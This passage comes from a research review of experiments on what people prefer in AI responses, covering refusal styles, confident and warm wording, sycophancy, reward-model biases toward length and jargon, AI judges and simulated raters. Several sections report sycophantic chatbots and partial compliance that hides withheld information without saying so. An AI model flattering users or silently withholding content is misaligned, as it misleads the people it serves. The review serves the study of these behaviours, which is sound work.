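Fu and Li borrow a theory of salience from economics, in which people give extra weight to whatever differs most from the average of the options in front of them. If two responses have 100 and 400 words, each differs from their average of 250 by 60%. With 200 and 250 words, each differs from the average by only 11%. An experiment that draws lengths of 100, 200 and 400 words independently will often produce big contrasts, whereas two samples from the same model are usually closer in length. Length could therefore look more important in the experiment than it is in ordinary use.

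In theory, salience can reverse the sign of an effect. Fu and Li looked for reversals in an experiment on hotel rooms with 4 to 22 attributes. The effects of minor attributes such as the pillows changed sign between versions, while those of the view and the internet connection were stable. Few of the estimates were statistically significant, so many of the reversals may be noise. But the stable results suggest that conjoint experiments are most reliable for the attributes people care about most.

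Raters of written responses can see attributes that the researchers don't vary, such as clarity and tone. But if two rewrites of one response differ only in their citations, raters have nothing else to choose by, so the result can't show how often citations would outweigh differences in substance.

### Comparisons with real decisions

The best evidence that conjoint experiments can predict real behavior comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to vote on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and cast a secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those votes with a survey of 1,979 citizens of the same towns. The survey used the seven attributes from the leaflets, and each person judged applicants in one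 of five formats. A separate group of students and university staff took the forced-choice version.

The table gives the gap between survey and referendum for 21 attribute effects, in percentage points:

| Survey format | Average gap | Largest gap | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two tables, forced choice | 4 | 21 | – |
| Two written descriptions | 3 | 15 | 63% |
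| One table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One written description | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two tables, forced choice (university sample) | 7 | 28 | – |

In the referendums, coming from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia instead of the Netherlands raised rejection by 15 to 19 points. Both formats with two tables reproduced this penalty well. The single written description did not, even though it looked most like the real leaflet. Hainmueller and colleagues think that comparing two applicants made people take the task more seriously, which would explain why fewer of them accepted everyone. The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants would be rejected. The format with the smallest gaps gave a predicted rejection rate of 21%, but the actual rate was 37%.

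This result is encouraging for relative effects, but the setting was unusually favorable. The researchers knew exactly what information the voters had received and could copy it into the survey, which Fu and Li give as a main reason for the close match. A person reading an AI response has no list of attributes and may not notice an error. The closest Swiss equivalent to comparing two responses is the pair of written descriptions, which understated the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants by 5 to 8 points. Even those descriptions, unlike AI responses, stated every attribute outright. The poor results from the university sample are also a reason not to use whichever raters are easiest to recruit. The gap for forced choices, the usual format for comparing AI responses, was twice that for accepting or rejecting each option, which is another reason to ask for a separate rating of each response.

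Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, got a much less encouraging result. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants, including their cover letters, in a survey, which 480 finished. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 points in real life but had no effect in the survey. Having started college and dropped out raised the chance by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points in real life but lowered it by 5 points in the survey.

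Employers might hide ethnic discrimination from researchers, but they have little reason to lie about dropouts. The mismatch also remained when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at employers who took more time or were less inclined to give socially desirable answers. Realistic materials and attentive respondents were therefore not enough to remove the mismatch.

One possible reason is that inviting an applicant takes an employer's time and money, while ticking a box does not. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that surveys may predict low-stakes decisions better, and *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites a theory that intentions match behavior more closely when little is at risk. Voting for a response on a website is a low-stakes decision, so a conjoint experiment may predict such votes fairly well. Following a chatbot's medical advice can be risky, and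 a preference for one wording over another may do little to predict who will follow it.

### Choosing a design

To predict the effect of a change to a product, researchers should take the prompts, the competing responses and the other attributes from that product's traffic, and randomize only the attribute that might change. Rare combinations then get little weight, which is right because few users will see them.

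An even and independent spread of attributes is better for finding out what raters respond to or for guiding training. Training can produce combinations that current traffic lacks, and the experiment has to include them to measure their effects, so it should exclude only impossible combinations. The results should also include separate effects for correct and incorrect responses. A reader who knows that citations add 20 points in one case and subtract 10 in the other can calculate the average effect for any mix of the two.

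A developer who needs both can choose a mix in between. If 90% of real responses are correct, an experiment could use 75% correct responses and reweight the results to 90%. Leaving the competing responses aside, the effective sample size is then 89% of the actual one, and the experiment includes 2,000 incorrect responses out of 8,000 instead of 800. If a later model is correct only 60% of the time, the developer can reweight the same choices to 60%. The effective sample size is again 89% of the actual one, and the estimated effect of citations falls from 17 points to 8.

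## What have randomized experiments shown that people prefer?

Most experiments on AI responses vary only one or two attributes, and many measure satisfaction, belief or trust instead of choices, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. Still, refusing a request seems to matter more than any change of style.

### Refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate eight responses each, 3,840 in total. Each request looked harmless, such as how to make fire without matches, and came with a motive for the participant to imagine. The motive was either innocent (a camping trip) or malicious (destroying evidence). GPT-4o wrote five responses to every request:

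- Direct refusal: declines and says nothing more.
- Explained refusal: declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection: declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance: gives general information without usable specifics, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- Full compliance: answers the request.

The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups. One group got full answers to innocent requests and some form of refusal to malicious ones, and the other group got the reverse. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales. The table shows the difference from full compliance, which averaged 5.5 for satisfaction:

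| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −3.08 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.42 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

Participants liked full compliance best whatever the motive, and partial compliance reduced satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. One reason may be that many participants didn't notice when a partially compliant response withheld something. They rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation, even though it hides the fact that something is being withheld.

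The experiment compares responses that differ in several ways at once, because a direct refusal is one short sentence and partial compliance is a paragraph with some information. The requests were also mild. Someone who asks about the benefits of a balanced diet may need only a general answer, so partial compliance might do worse when the details matter. PRISM participants also gave lower ratings to refusals and disclaimers, though these were not randomized.

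Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals than people with innocent ones, but their regression doesn't support this. It has terms for response type, motive, their interactions, and whether the response suited the motive. The last term is determined by the others, so the model has eleven coefficients for only ten average ratings, and many sets of coefficients fit equally well. The average ratings are the same for all of these sets and can be recovered by adding the published coefficients. In those averages, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction more when the motive was innocent (3.9 points) than when it was malicious (about 3.0).

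The researchers then looked at how nine language models responded to the same kind of request and to 440 others that sounded harmful. The models used partial compliance less often than the other forms of refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, while Claude tended to use redirection. Five reward models and GPT-4o also scored all five types of response. Partial compliance often got the lowest score of the four refusals, and several of these six judges ranked direct refusal first when the prompt included a malicious motive. But the judges disagreed, and two of the reward models ranked full compliance first even for requests that sounded harmful.

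The reward models' scores conflict with the preferences of the person making the request. The models may still reflect their own raters' judgments accurately, because those raters may have been asked whether a response was safe rather than whether it would satisfy the user. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse differently.

### Confident wording

In an early experiment on tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*) used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or technical language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 of the 1,500 responses for errors themselves.

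Crowdworkers rated assertive and complex responses slightly higher in quality than ordinary ones, and cautious responses lowest. They missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, even though the researchers found fewer.

The instructions changed more than the tone. Telling a model to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison of errors, but the remaining cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When one model was told to sound unsure about how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make regular gin instead. We can learn little about the effect of tone from a low rating for that answer. The people who checked for errors had also designed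 the experiment, which is another reason to treat the results with some caution.

Later work has controlled the content more tightly and added a middle level of confidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) crossed two levels of detail with three levels of confidence. Brief answers had one fact and one source, and detailed answers had at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. Hedged answers used words like "might", confident ones used words like "undoubtedly", and neutral ones used neither. The 304 participants each judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI answer, and the researchers measured how far the ratings moved toward the AI's position.

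| Confidence of the answer | Average movement toward the AI |
|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points |
| Confident | 13.2 points |

Because every level of confidence appeared equally often with each level of detail, these are marginal means. The differences of 5.0 and 2.6 points from the hedged answers are in effect AMCEs for belief rather than choice. When the answer was hedged, extra detail moved people by a further 3.7 points (standard error 1.2). Detail and a neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides, while a confident tone had no clear effect on switching.

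Some of the neutral answers' advantage may come from how the researchers produced the texts rather than from moderate confidence. A language model wrote the neutral answers first and then rewrote them to add hedges or certainty, so only the hedged and certain answers were exposed to any side effects of rewriting. Some of the hedged answers were strange, such as one with the claim that the 2016 Olympics "might be" in Rio de Janeiro, followed by a citation to an encyclopedia.

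Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read the AI's answers, but the AI was always right about the factual claims, so the experiment can't show whether confident wording helps spread errors. It also didn't measure which answers people liked, and someone can be convinced by an answer but still wish it were shorter.

### Warm and agreeable chatbots

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly and three incorrectly. A random half of the participants saw answers rewritten in a warm style, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words, emojis and a friendly closing line. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

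| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 2.1 times | 0.03 |
| Agreed with a correct answer | 1.9 times | 0.06 |
| Chose the correct answer, all questions | 1.2 times | 0.23 |
| Opened an ordinary website | 0.6 times | 0.50 |
| Opened another AI source | 1.3 times | 0.75 |

The paper emphasizes the first row, where the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.9. But the second row is nearly the same, so warmth may just make people more inclined to agree, whether or not the answer is right. Warmth had no clear effect on checking, which seemed to be mostly habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did.

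The estimates also adjust for things that participants reported after reading the answers, including how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Like the adjustment for length in the flood-barrier experiment, this may remove part of the effect and bias the estimate of the rest. Yazan and colleagues did not ask which chatbot people preferred. They used trust in chatbots to predict behavior, not as an outcome that warmth might change.

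Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, come closer to measuring preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say their chosen AI had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

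More sycophancy is not always more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with one of several versions of a chatbot. On five-point scales, an objective version scored 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than the ordinary version. The most sycophantic version did no better than the ordinary one, and its satisfaction score was about 0.1 points lower. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found that people slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the baseline. Participants in that study had some reason to answer honestly, because the researchers gave some of them the chatbot they had asked for.

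These results are consistent with each other if ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as people want. Making a chatbot less agreeable would then lower its approval, while making it more agreeable would not raise it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that companies may have tuned their models to this point. An experiment that compared only the objective and the most sycophantic versions would not have shown that approval levels off between them. All three studies varied the chatbot's whole manner, so they don't show whether people were reacting to agreement, praise or something else that changed at the same time.

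### Choosing between described assistants

Health researchers often study chatbots with discrete choice experiments, which are closely related to conjoint experiments. A participant might choose between an assistant that is 95% accurate but stores personal data and one that is 85% accurate and stores nothing. Participants see only these descriptions and don't read answers from either assistant. Accuracy is often the most important attribute, which seems at first to conflict with the evidence that people reward confident wording.

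The difference is that a description tells people how accurate the assistant is. In the earlier invented example with fact-check verdicts, a verdict of "correct" added 40 points. A confident tone added 12, 10 of them because it made the response seem correct. Suppose raters who have to judge for themselves believe 75% of correct responses and 50% of incorrect ones. Being correct then adds only (0.75 − 0.50) × 40 = 10 points.

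| What people know | Effect of being correct | Effect of a confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| They are told which response is correct | 40 points | 2 points |
| They have to judge for themselves | 10 points | 12 points |

The same people would put accuracy far ahead of tone in a discrete choice experiment but slightly behind it when reading real responses. They care about accuracy equally in both cases, but they often can't tell whether a real response is accurate. Hosking and colleagues found something like this in a separate, observational part of their study, with 900 responses. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The analysis counted only errors that other crowdworkers had noticed, so the ratings may have reflected actual errors even less.

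Rankings of attributes also depend on the levels that the researchers choose. A common formula is

importance = (highest value − lowest value) / sum of the same difference for all attributes,

where "value" is how much a level adds to an option's appeal in the fitted model. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.04, good privacy is worth 0.6 and a friendly manner is worth 0.4.

| Accuracy levels in the experiment | Accuracy | Privacy | Friendliness |
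|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 95% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% to 95% | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Accuracy falls from first place to last, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the available assistants are all 90% to 95% accurate, the second row better indicates what will decide people's choices between them.

Discrete choice experiments are useful for predicting which service people would sign up for after reading a description or an official rating, but much less useful for predicting which of two answers a rater will prefer.

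### The missing conjoint experiment

Nobody seems to have published a full conjoint experiment on real AI responses that reports AMCEs, at least not on arXiv. The closest is a small preliminary study, *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*. It varied nine style features, such as friendliness, complexity and authoritativeness, at three levels each. With three questions, this gave 3 × 3⁹ = 59,049 possible responses.

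Ten British participants used sliders to change one of nine features at a time and picked the version they liked best. Each step is in principle a controlled comparison, because the other eight features stay fixed. But their values come from the participant's earlier choices rather than being set at random, so the comparisons increasingly involve responses the participant already likes. This method efficiently finds a person's favorite style, but it doesn't produce average marginal component effects (AMCEs).

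The study also reports that personality affects which styles people like. Extraverts, for example, preferred less friendly responses. Ten people are far too few to establish this, however many choices each one makes, because each person has only one personality score. Only 162 of the 600 choices were left after filtering.

Between them, the existing experiments have most of the parts of a conjoint design:

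| Experiment | What varied | Real responses | Attributes randomized together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Type of refusal, user's motive | Yes | Only one attribute of the response | Ratings |
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertiveness, complexity | Yes | No, one at a time | Ratings, reported errors |
| Wu and colleagues | Detail, confidence | Yes | Yes | Belief |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warmth, correctness | Yes | Yes | Agreement, accuracy, checking |
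| The three-chatbot sycophancy test | Sycophancy | Yes | Only one attribute | Choice |
| The slider study | Nine style features | Yes | No, users set them | Choice |
| Health chatbot experiments | Accuracy, privacy and others | No | Yes | Choice |

A researcher could fill the gap by adding correctness as a third attribute to Wu and colleagues' crossed design and asking people to choose between two answers. This probably wouldn't require new software, because *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes an open-source platform that generates texts and images from profiles the researcher specifies in advance. The paper advises researchers to review the generated material, which would probably take the most work, and to publish the prompts along with it.

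### Simulated raters

Some researchers hope to save money by having language models simulate human participants. Hung, Midha and colleagues (September 2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published conjoint studies about politics with a total of 13 experimental setups. Each simulated participant received the demographic details of a real one and judged the same profiles. The researchers used five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3.

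| What they compared with the human data | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appeared among the chosen profiles | Close enough in every setup and for every model |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually the same for around 70% of levels or more |
| Size of the AMCEs | Typical error often above 5 percentage points |
| Effects that depend on subgroups or other attributes | Less reliable than the overall AMCEs |
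| Individual choices | No model met the standard |

The success in the first row means little, because the test is very easy to pass. In the earlier example where citations had an AMCE of +8 points, 54% of the chosen responses had citations. If simulated raters had exactly the opposite preference, 46% would. Those two results are about 0.06 apart on the distance measure used by Hung and colleagues, who counted anything under 0.3 as a match.

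The errors in the third row are more serious. Hung and colleagues note that the median AMCE in 15 widely cited conjoint experiments was 5 points, so the typical error was often as large as a typical effect. A developer could learn from such a simulation that citations probably help, but not whether they help more than a warm tone does. The results also varied more between models than sampling error would explain.

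The failure on individual choices is less serious than it sounds, because people repeat their own choices only about 75% of the time. Even a second answer from the same person would barely pass a standard of about 70%.

It is hard to say how well the results apply to other experiments. The models' training data may have included these studies, which would make their performance look better than it would on a new study. On the other hand, Hung and colleagues deliberately chose cheaper models over the most advanced ones.

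Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models differed widely in how well they reproduced the results of an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some participants also saw a label with an AI's verdict on each headline. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated headlines that favored their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favored the other side. GPT-5.2 reproduced most of this gap (0.43 points), while a small Llama model showed none. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the human ratings and 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, but 17% in the Llama model's. Newer models may therefore be better stand-ins for people, though this result may not hold for other tasks.

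Neither study asked simulated participants to choose between AI responses. Simulating that choice poses an additional difficulty, because many of the effects in this section probably depend on what people don't know. A language model that can correctly state how long cooked rice keeps is less likely to choose a confident wrong answer than a person who doesn't know. Researchers can tell the model to play someone with no knowledge of food safety, but it then has to predict which mistakes that person would miss, and experiments with human raters are supposed to replace such predictions. Simulated raters are better suited to pilot runs, a use that Hung and colleagues also suggest, because a rough idea of an effect's direction is enough to improve the design before researchers pay for human participants.

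## What do these effects reveal about a reward model's objective?

A reward model can score the same texts that raters choose between, so researchers can compare an attribute's effect on the raters' choices with its effect on the model's scores. This comparison helps show what the model has learned to reward.

The effect on raters and the effect on the reward model have to be measured on the same texts. If raters saw padded responses while the reward model scored naturally long ones, any difference between the two effects could come from the texts. The raters should also resemble the people whose choices trained the model and answer the same question, which may not have been the case in the refusal study.

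### Four possible results

| Affects raters | Affects the score | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned the raters' preference | Keep it, or change how raters judge |
| Yes | No | The model has missed something | Collect pairs that differ in the attribute, or help the model detect it |
| No | Yes | The attribute is a clue to something else | Add pairs in which the clue misleads, or edit the model |
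| No | No | The attribute doesn't matter on average | Leave the reward alone |

If a confident tone raises both the reward model's score for a response and the chance that raters choose it, the model has copied its raters correctly. This is still a problem if raters like confidence only because they mistake it for accuracy. More ratings of the same kind would not remove this bias, because the raters share it. The developer could give raters fact-checks or more time, or could deliberately overrule them.

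If an attribute affects raters' choices but not the reward model's scores, it may have hardly varied in the training pairs, and training on new pairs in which it varies could fix the problem. But a small reward model may be unable to tell whether a proof is correct, however many proofs it is trained on, and would need a separate tool to check them.

The imagined reward model in the first section is an example of the third case. It rewarded length, which raters didn't care about, because it couldn't check correctness very well. Training it on pairs in which the longer response often loses would weaken this effect, but would also make it less accurate at predicting choices between ordinary responses. Improving its ability to check correctness would avoid that loss of accuracy.

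In the fourth case, an average of zero can result from groups of raters with opposite tastes. People and models can also have matching averages but trade one attribute against another differently. Hung and colleagues found that simulated participants chose each attribute level about as often as people did, but didn't consistently choose the same combinations. A reward model could likewise match raters on correctness and length separately, yet differ from them when comparing a short, correct response with a long, incorrect one.

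Researchers can test an attribute's effect on the reward model's score in two directions. In *RewardExplainer*, a language model adds the attribute to the lower-scoring response in a pair and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If adding the attribute raises the score and removing it lowers the score, the rewriter's style is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably push both scores the same way.

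### Putting points and percentages on one scale

The Bradley–Terry formula converts differences in reward model scores into percentages that can be compared with raters' choices. The predicted share of raters who would choose the version with the attribute is sigmoid(r(with) − r(without)), so a difference of 0.5 points corresponds to 62%. The comparable human figure is the share of raters who choose that version when shown both. The AMCE is a different quantity because it averages over other competing responses.

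The conversion has to come before the averaging. Suppose warmth adds 3 points to one response and takes 1 point from another.

| Calculation | Predicted preference for warmth |
|---|---|
| Average the differences, then convert | 73% |
| Convert each difference, then average | 61% |
| Count how often the warm version scores higher | 50% |

The 61% is the figure to compare with the raters' average. Counting the pairs in which the model scores the warm version higher can mislead, even if the model predicts raters' choices perfectly. If 40% of raters would choose the warm version in each pair, a model that predicted this accurately would always score that version lower, so it would win 0% of the pairs.

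Some reward models are also overconfident. If a 2-point lead predicts 88% agreement among raters but only 73% agree, halving all the differences corrects the scale. Researchers should fit this correction on ordinary pairs, because fitting it to the attribute under study could hide the difference they are looking for.

### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judged the same texts for five attributes. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the attribute, and rewrote the result to weaken it again. The two rewrites formed a pair, as in RATE. The questions used to test length, structure (use of lists) and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those used for sycophancy contained an opinion, and those used for vagueness were about language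 processing research.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. They were paid online raters for four of the attributes, and three of the researchers for vagueness. The study used four open reward models with the same training data, as well as three commercial models acting as judges. It reports two measures:

- Skew: the share of pairs in which the version with more of the attribute wins.
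- Miscalibration: the share of pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree.

| Attribute | Raters' skew | Reward models' skew |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models' | about 61% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower |

Structure affects both raters and reward models. Sycophancy affects neither very much, though the commercial judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Raters disliked jargon, which had almost no effect on the reward models. Length is a worse case than any of the four above, because the models rewarded it even though raters disliked it. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation between having more of an attribute and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

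The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, but the raters also disagreed with each other. For length, the published agreement rate implies that all three raters made the same choice in only about 16% of pairs. Random choices would have produced about 25%, or slightly less because raters could also declare a tie. The majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, so even a model that always chose the shorter one would have contradicted it that often. Skew is therefore more informative than miscalibration here, even with only 89 majority verdicts on length. The 95% interval for the 33.7% is about 24% to 44%, well below the models' 60.1%.

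Side effects of the rewriting may explain part of the result for vagueness. In the paper's printed example, the vague response is a series of labeled points and the specific one is ordinary prose, so the difference in structure might have affected the reward models' scores.

To find the source of the reward models' scoring patterns, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. These figures are observational, so the jargon result may partly reflect expertise that accompanies jargon in ordinary responses. But they suggest that jargon had little effect on the reward models' scores because it had little effect in their training data. The new raters may have judged jargon differently because they were different people, or because they saw it without the expertise.

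### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models. They took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. For each attribute, they trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. For two of the attributes, they also included 250 ordinary pairs.

| Attribute | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
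|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. Agreement with human raters clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. It seems to have become slightly worse for structure and sycophancy, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. The models had already matched raters on structure and had favored sycophancy a little less than raters did.

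The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the response with the added attribute always loses, so the model learns to penalize the attribute instead of ignoring it. To train the model to ignore the attribute, a developer could add it to winners and losers equally often. No correction was needed for attributes that raters really do prefer, such as structure.

### Editing a finished reward model

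Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, correct reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, h. Its last step multiplies them by a list of weights, w, and adds up the results:

r = w · h + b.

The method changes only w:

1. A small neural network learns to measure seven attributes from h: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learns from natural differences between responses and, for every attribute except hedging, from rewrites that increase or decrease the attribute.
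2. For each attribute, the researchers calculate C, the covariance of each number in h with the measured attribute. They then subtract from w some or all of the part that points in the direction of C.
3. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the score varies with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It applies up to four edits.

Only the rewrites in step 1 are interventions, and they establish which direction represents "longer" or "more confident". The edits are based on covariances in ordinary responses, so they can be confounded. Suppose h consists of two numbers, correctness and length, each 1 or 0, and a reward model gives 1 point for correctness and nothing for length. In the invented population from the first section, C is 0.15 for correctness and 0.25 for length. A full-strength edit would change the weights to 0.74 for correctness and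 −0.44 for length. The original model had no length bias, but the edited model penalizes length because the edit removes all correlation between length and the score, including the part due to correctness.

Liu and colleagues limit this kind of damage by capping how much each edit can lower accuracy on held-out preferences. Across five reward models, their method raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points for the better of two retraining methods.

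However, the benchmarks suit this kind of edit. The one with the 18-point gain contains 1,000 pairs of arena responses, limited to pairs in which people had rejected a longer response with at least as much formatting. A program that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. The gain therefore shows that the edits weakened the influence of length and formatting, but not that the edited models agree better with people in general.

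Some biases are harder to remove in this way. *One Bias After Another* describes cases where the direction that carries a bias inside the model also carries the legitimate reward signal. All five reward models in its tests showed a statistically significant preference for agreement with the user, though the preference was much weaker in the four newer models than in the oldest.

### What AI judges respond to

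Many evaluations use a general-purpose language model as the judge. These judges can seem to overvalue or undervalue length, depending on whether researchers pad responses or compare existing ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose padded responses more often than people did. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), which compares verdicts on existing responses, found that AI judges gave longer responses systematically lower scores than people did. These results can both be true because longer responses in existing data often contain more information. People may value that information more than the judges do and also be more likely to reject padding.

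In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 judge also treated information and padding differently. Asking for more detail raised a response's win rate, but copying the same response three times lowered it. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects these verdicts mainly because longer responses contain more information. Lamparth and colleagues likewise think part of the correlation between length and reward is justified, and cite a finding that reward rises little after about 100 tokens.

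To make a causal comparison between people and AI judges, someone has to vary the attributes of the texts, not just show both groups the same ones. *DSArena* (2026), for example, compares human votes with those of three AI judges on the same 500 pairs of data analyses, but its results for nine features are only associations.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) studies AI judges on a much larger scale. In the study, 21 judges chose the better response in 50,013 pairs and separately said which response had more of each of 87 attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with a strong position bias. In one pair about home workouts, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, but all 19 found one response more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found the other more insightful.

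This suggests that judges often see the same qualities but weigh them differently. But they agreed much less on some of the most important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons. People showed a similar pattern, but the sample was only seven raters and 23 selected cases.

To estimate which attributes influence each judge's choices, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts those choices from the judge's own attribute comparisons. The weights are associations, and they write that the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation". A judge that prefers response A for some other reason may also rate A as clearer, and the regression would then assign weight to clarity. The weights were almost the same on different halves of the data, but that doesn't show that they are causal, because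 the same confounding would be present in both halves.

The weights can still be useful for prediction. Refitting them to each dataset's reference labels raised average agreement with those labels on new pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing the judges.

### Order effects that survive randomization

An AI judge that rates many responses in one conversation may be influenced by its earlier ratings. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% of those after an acceptance. The other two models showed similar patterns.

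Random ordering gives every response the same mix of predecessors on average, but it doesn't recover the rating that a response would get by itself. Suppose a judge accepts a response with probability sigmoid(quality − 1) if it has just accepted another one, and sigmoid(quality) otherwise. Suppose also that it accepts 60% of the predecessors.

| Quality | Rated alone | After an acceptance | Average over random orders |
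|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 79% |
| Difference | 15 points | 23 points | 20 points |

An attribute that raises quality by 1 has an effect of 15 points when the judge sees responses one at a time and 20 points when it sees them in shuffled batches, regardless of the number of batches. If human raters saw the responses one at a time, comparing their ratings with the batched judge's would suggest a difference in preferences that doesn't exist.

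The better response still has the higher average, so rankings usually stay correct. Comparisons between groups of responses are less reliable because the sigmoid is curved. Two responses with qualities of 3 and −1 have the same average quality as two with a quality of 1, but average acceptance is 61% for the first pair and 73% for the second. This would happen even without order effects. Li and Ding simulated two groups with equal average quality but different spreads. Ordinary averaging led to a false finding of a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150, because the extra data made the false difference more statistically significant.

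To correct this, they fit a model with terms for each item's quality, the previous rating, the first position and the batch, then compare groups by average quality. The standard test for such a model kept false positives near 5%. But the right average depends on the estimand. A researcher who wants to know what share of responses a judge will accept should average the percentages, as the AMCE does.

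### From reward to trained behavior

A correct reward model can still change attributes that it doesn't reward. RLHF usually maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model, which is the model before this training. If training could reach the exact optimum, each response to a prompt would have

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the invented population shows how often the base model gives each kind of response to one prompt. If β = 1 and the reward is 1 point for a correct response and 0 otherwise, training multiplies the probability of each correct response by e (about 2.72), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

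| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 40% | 58.5% |
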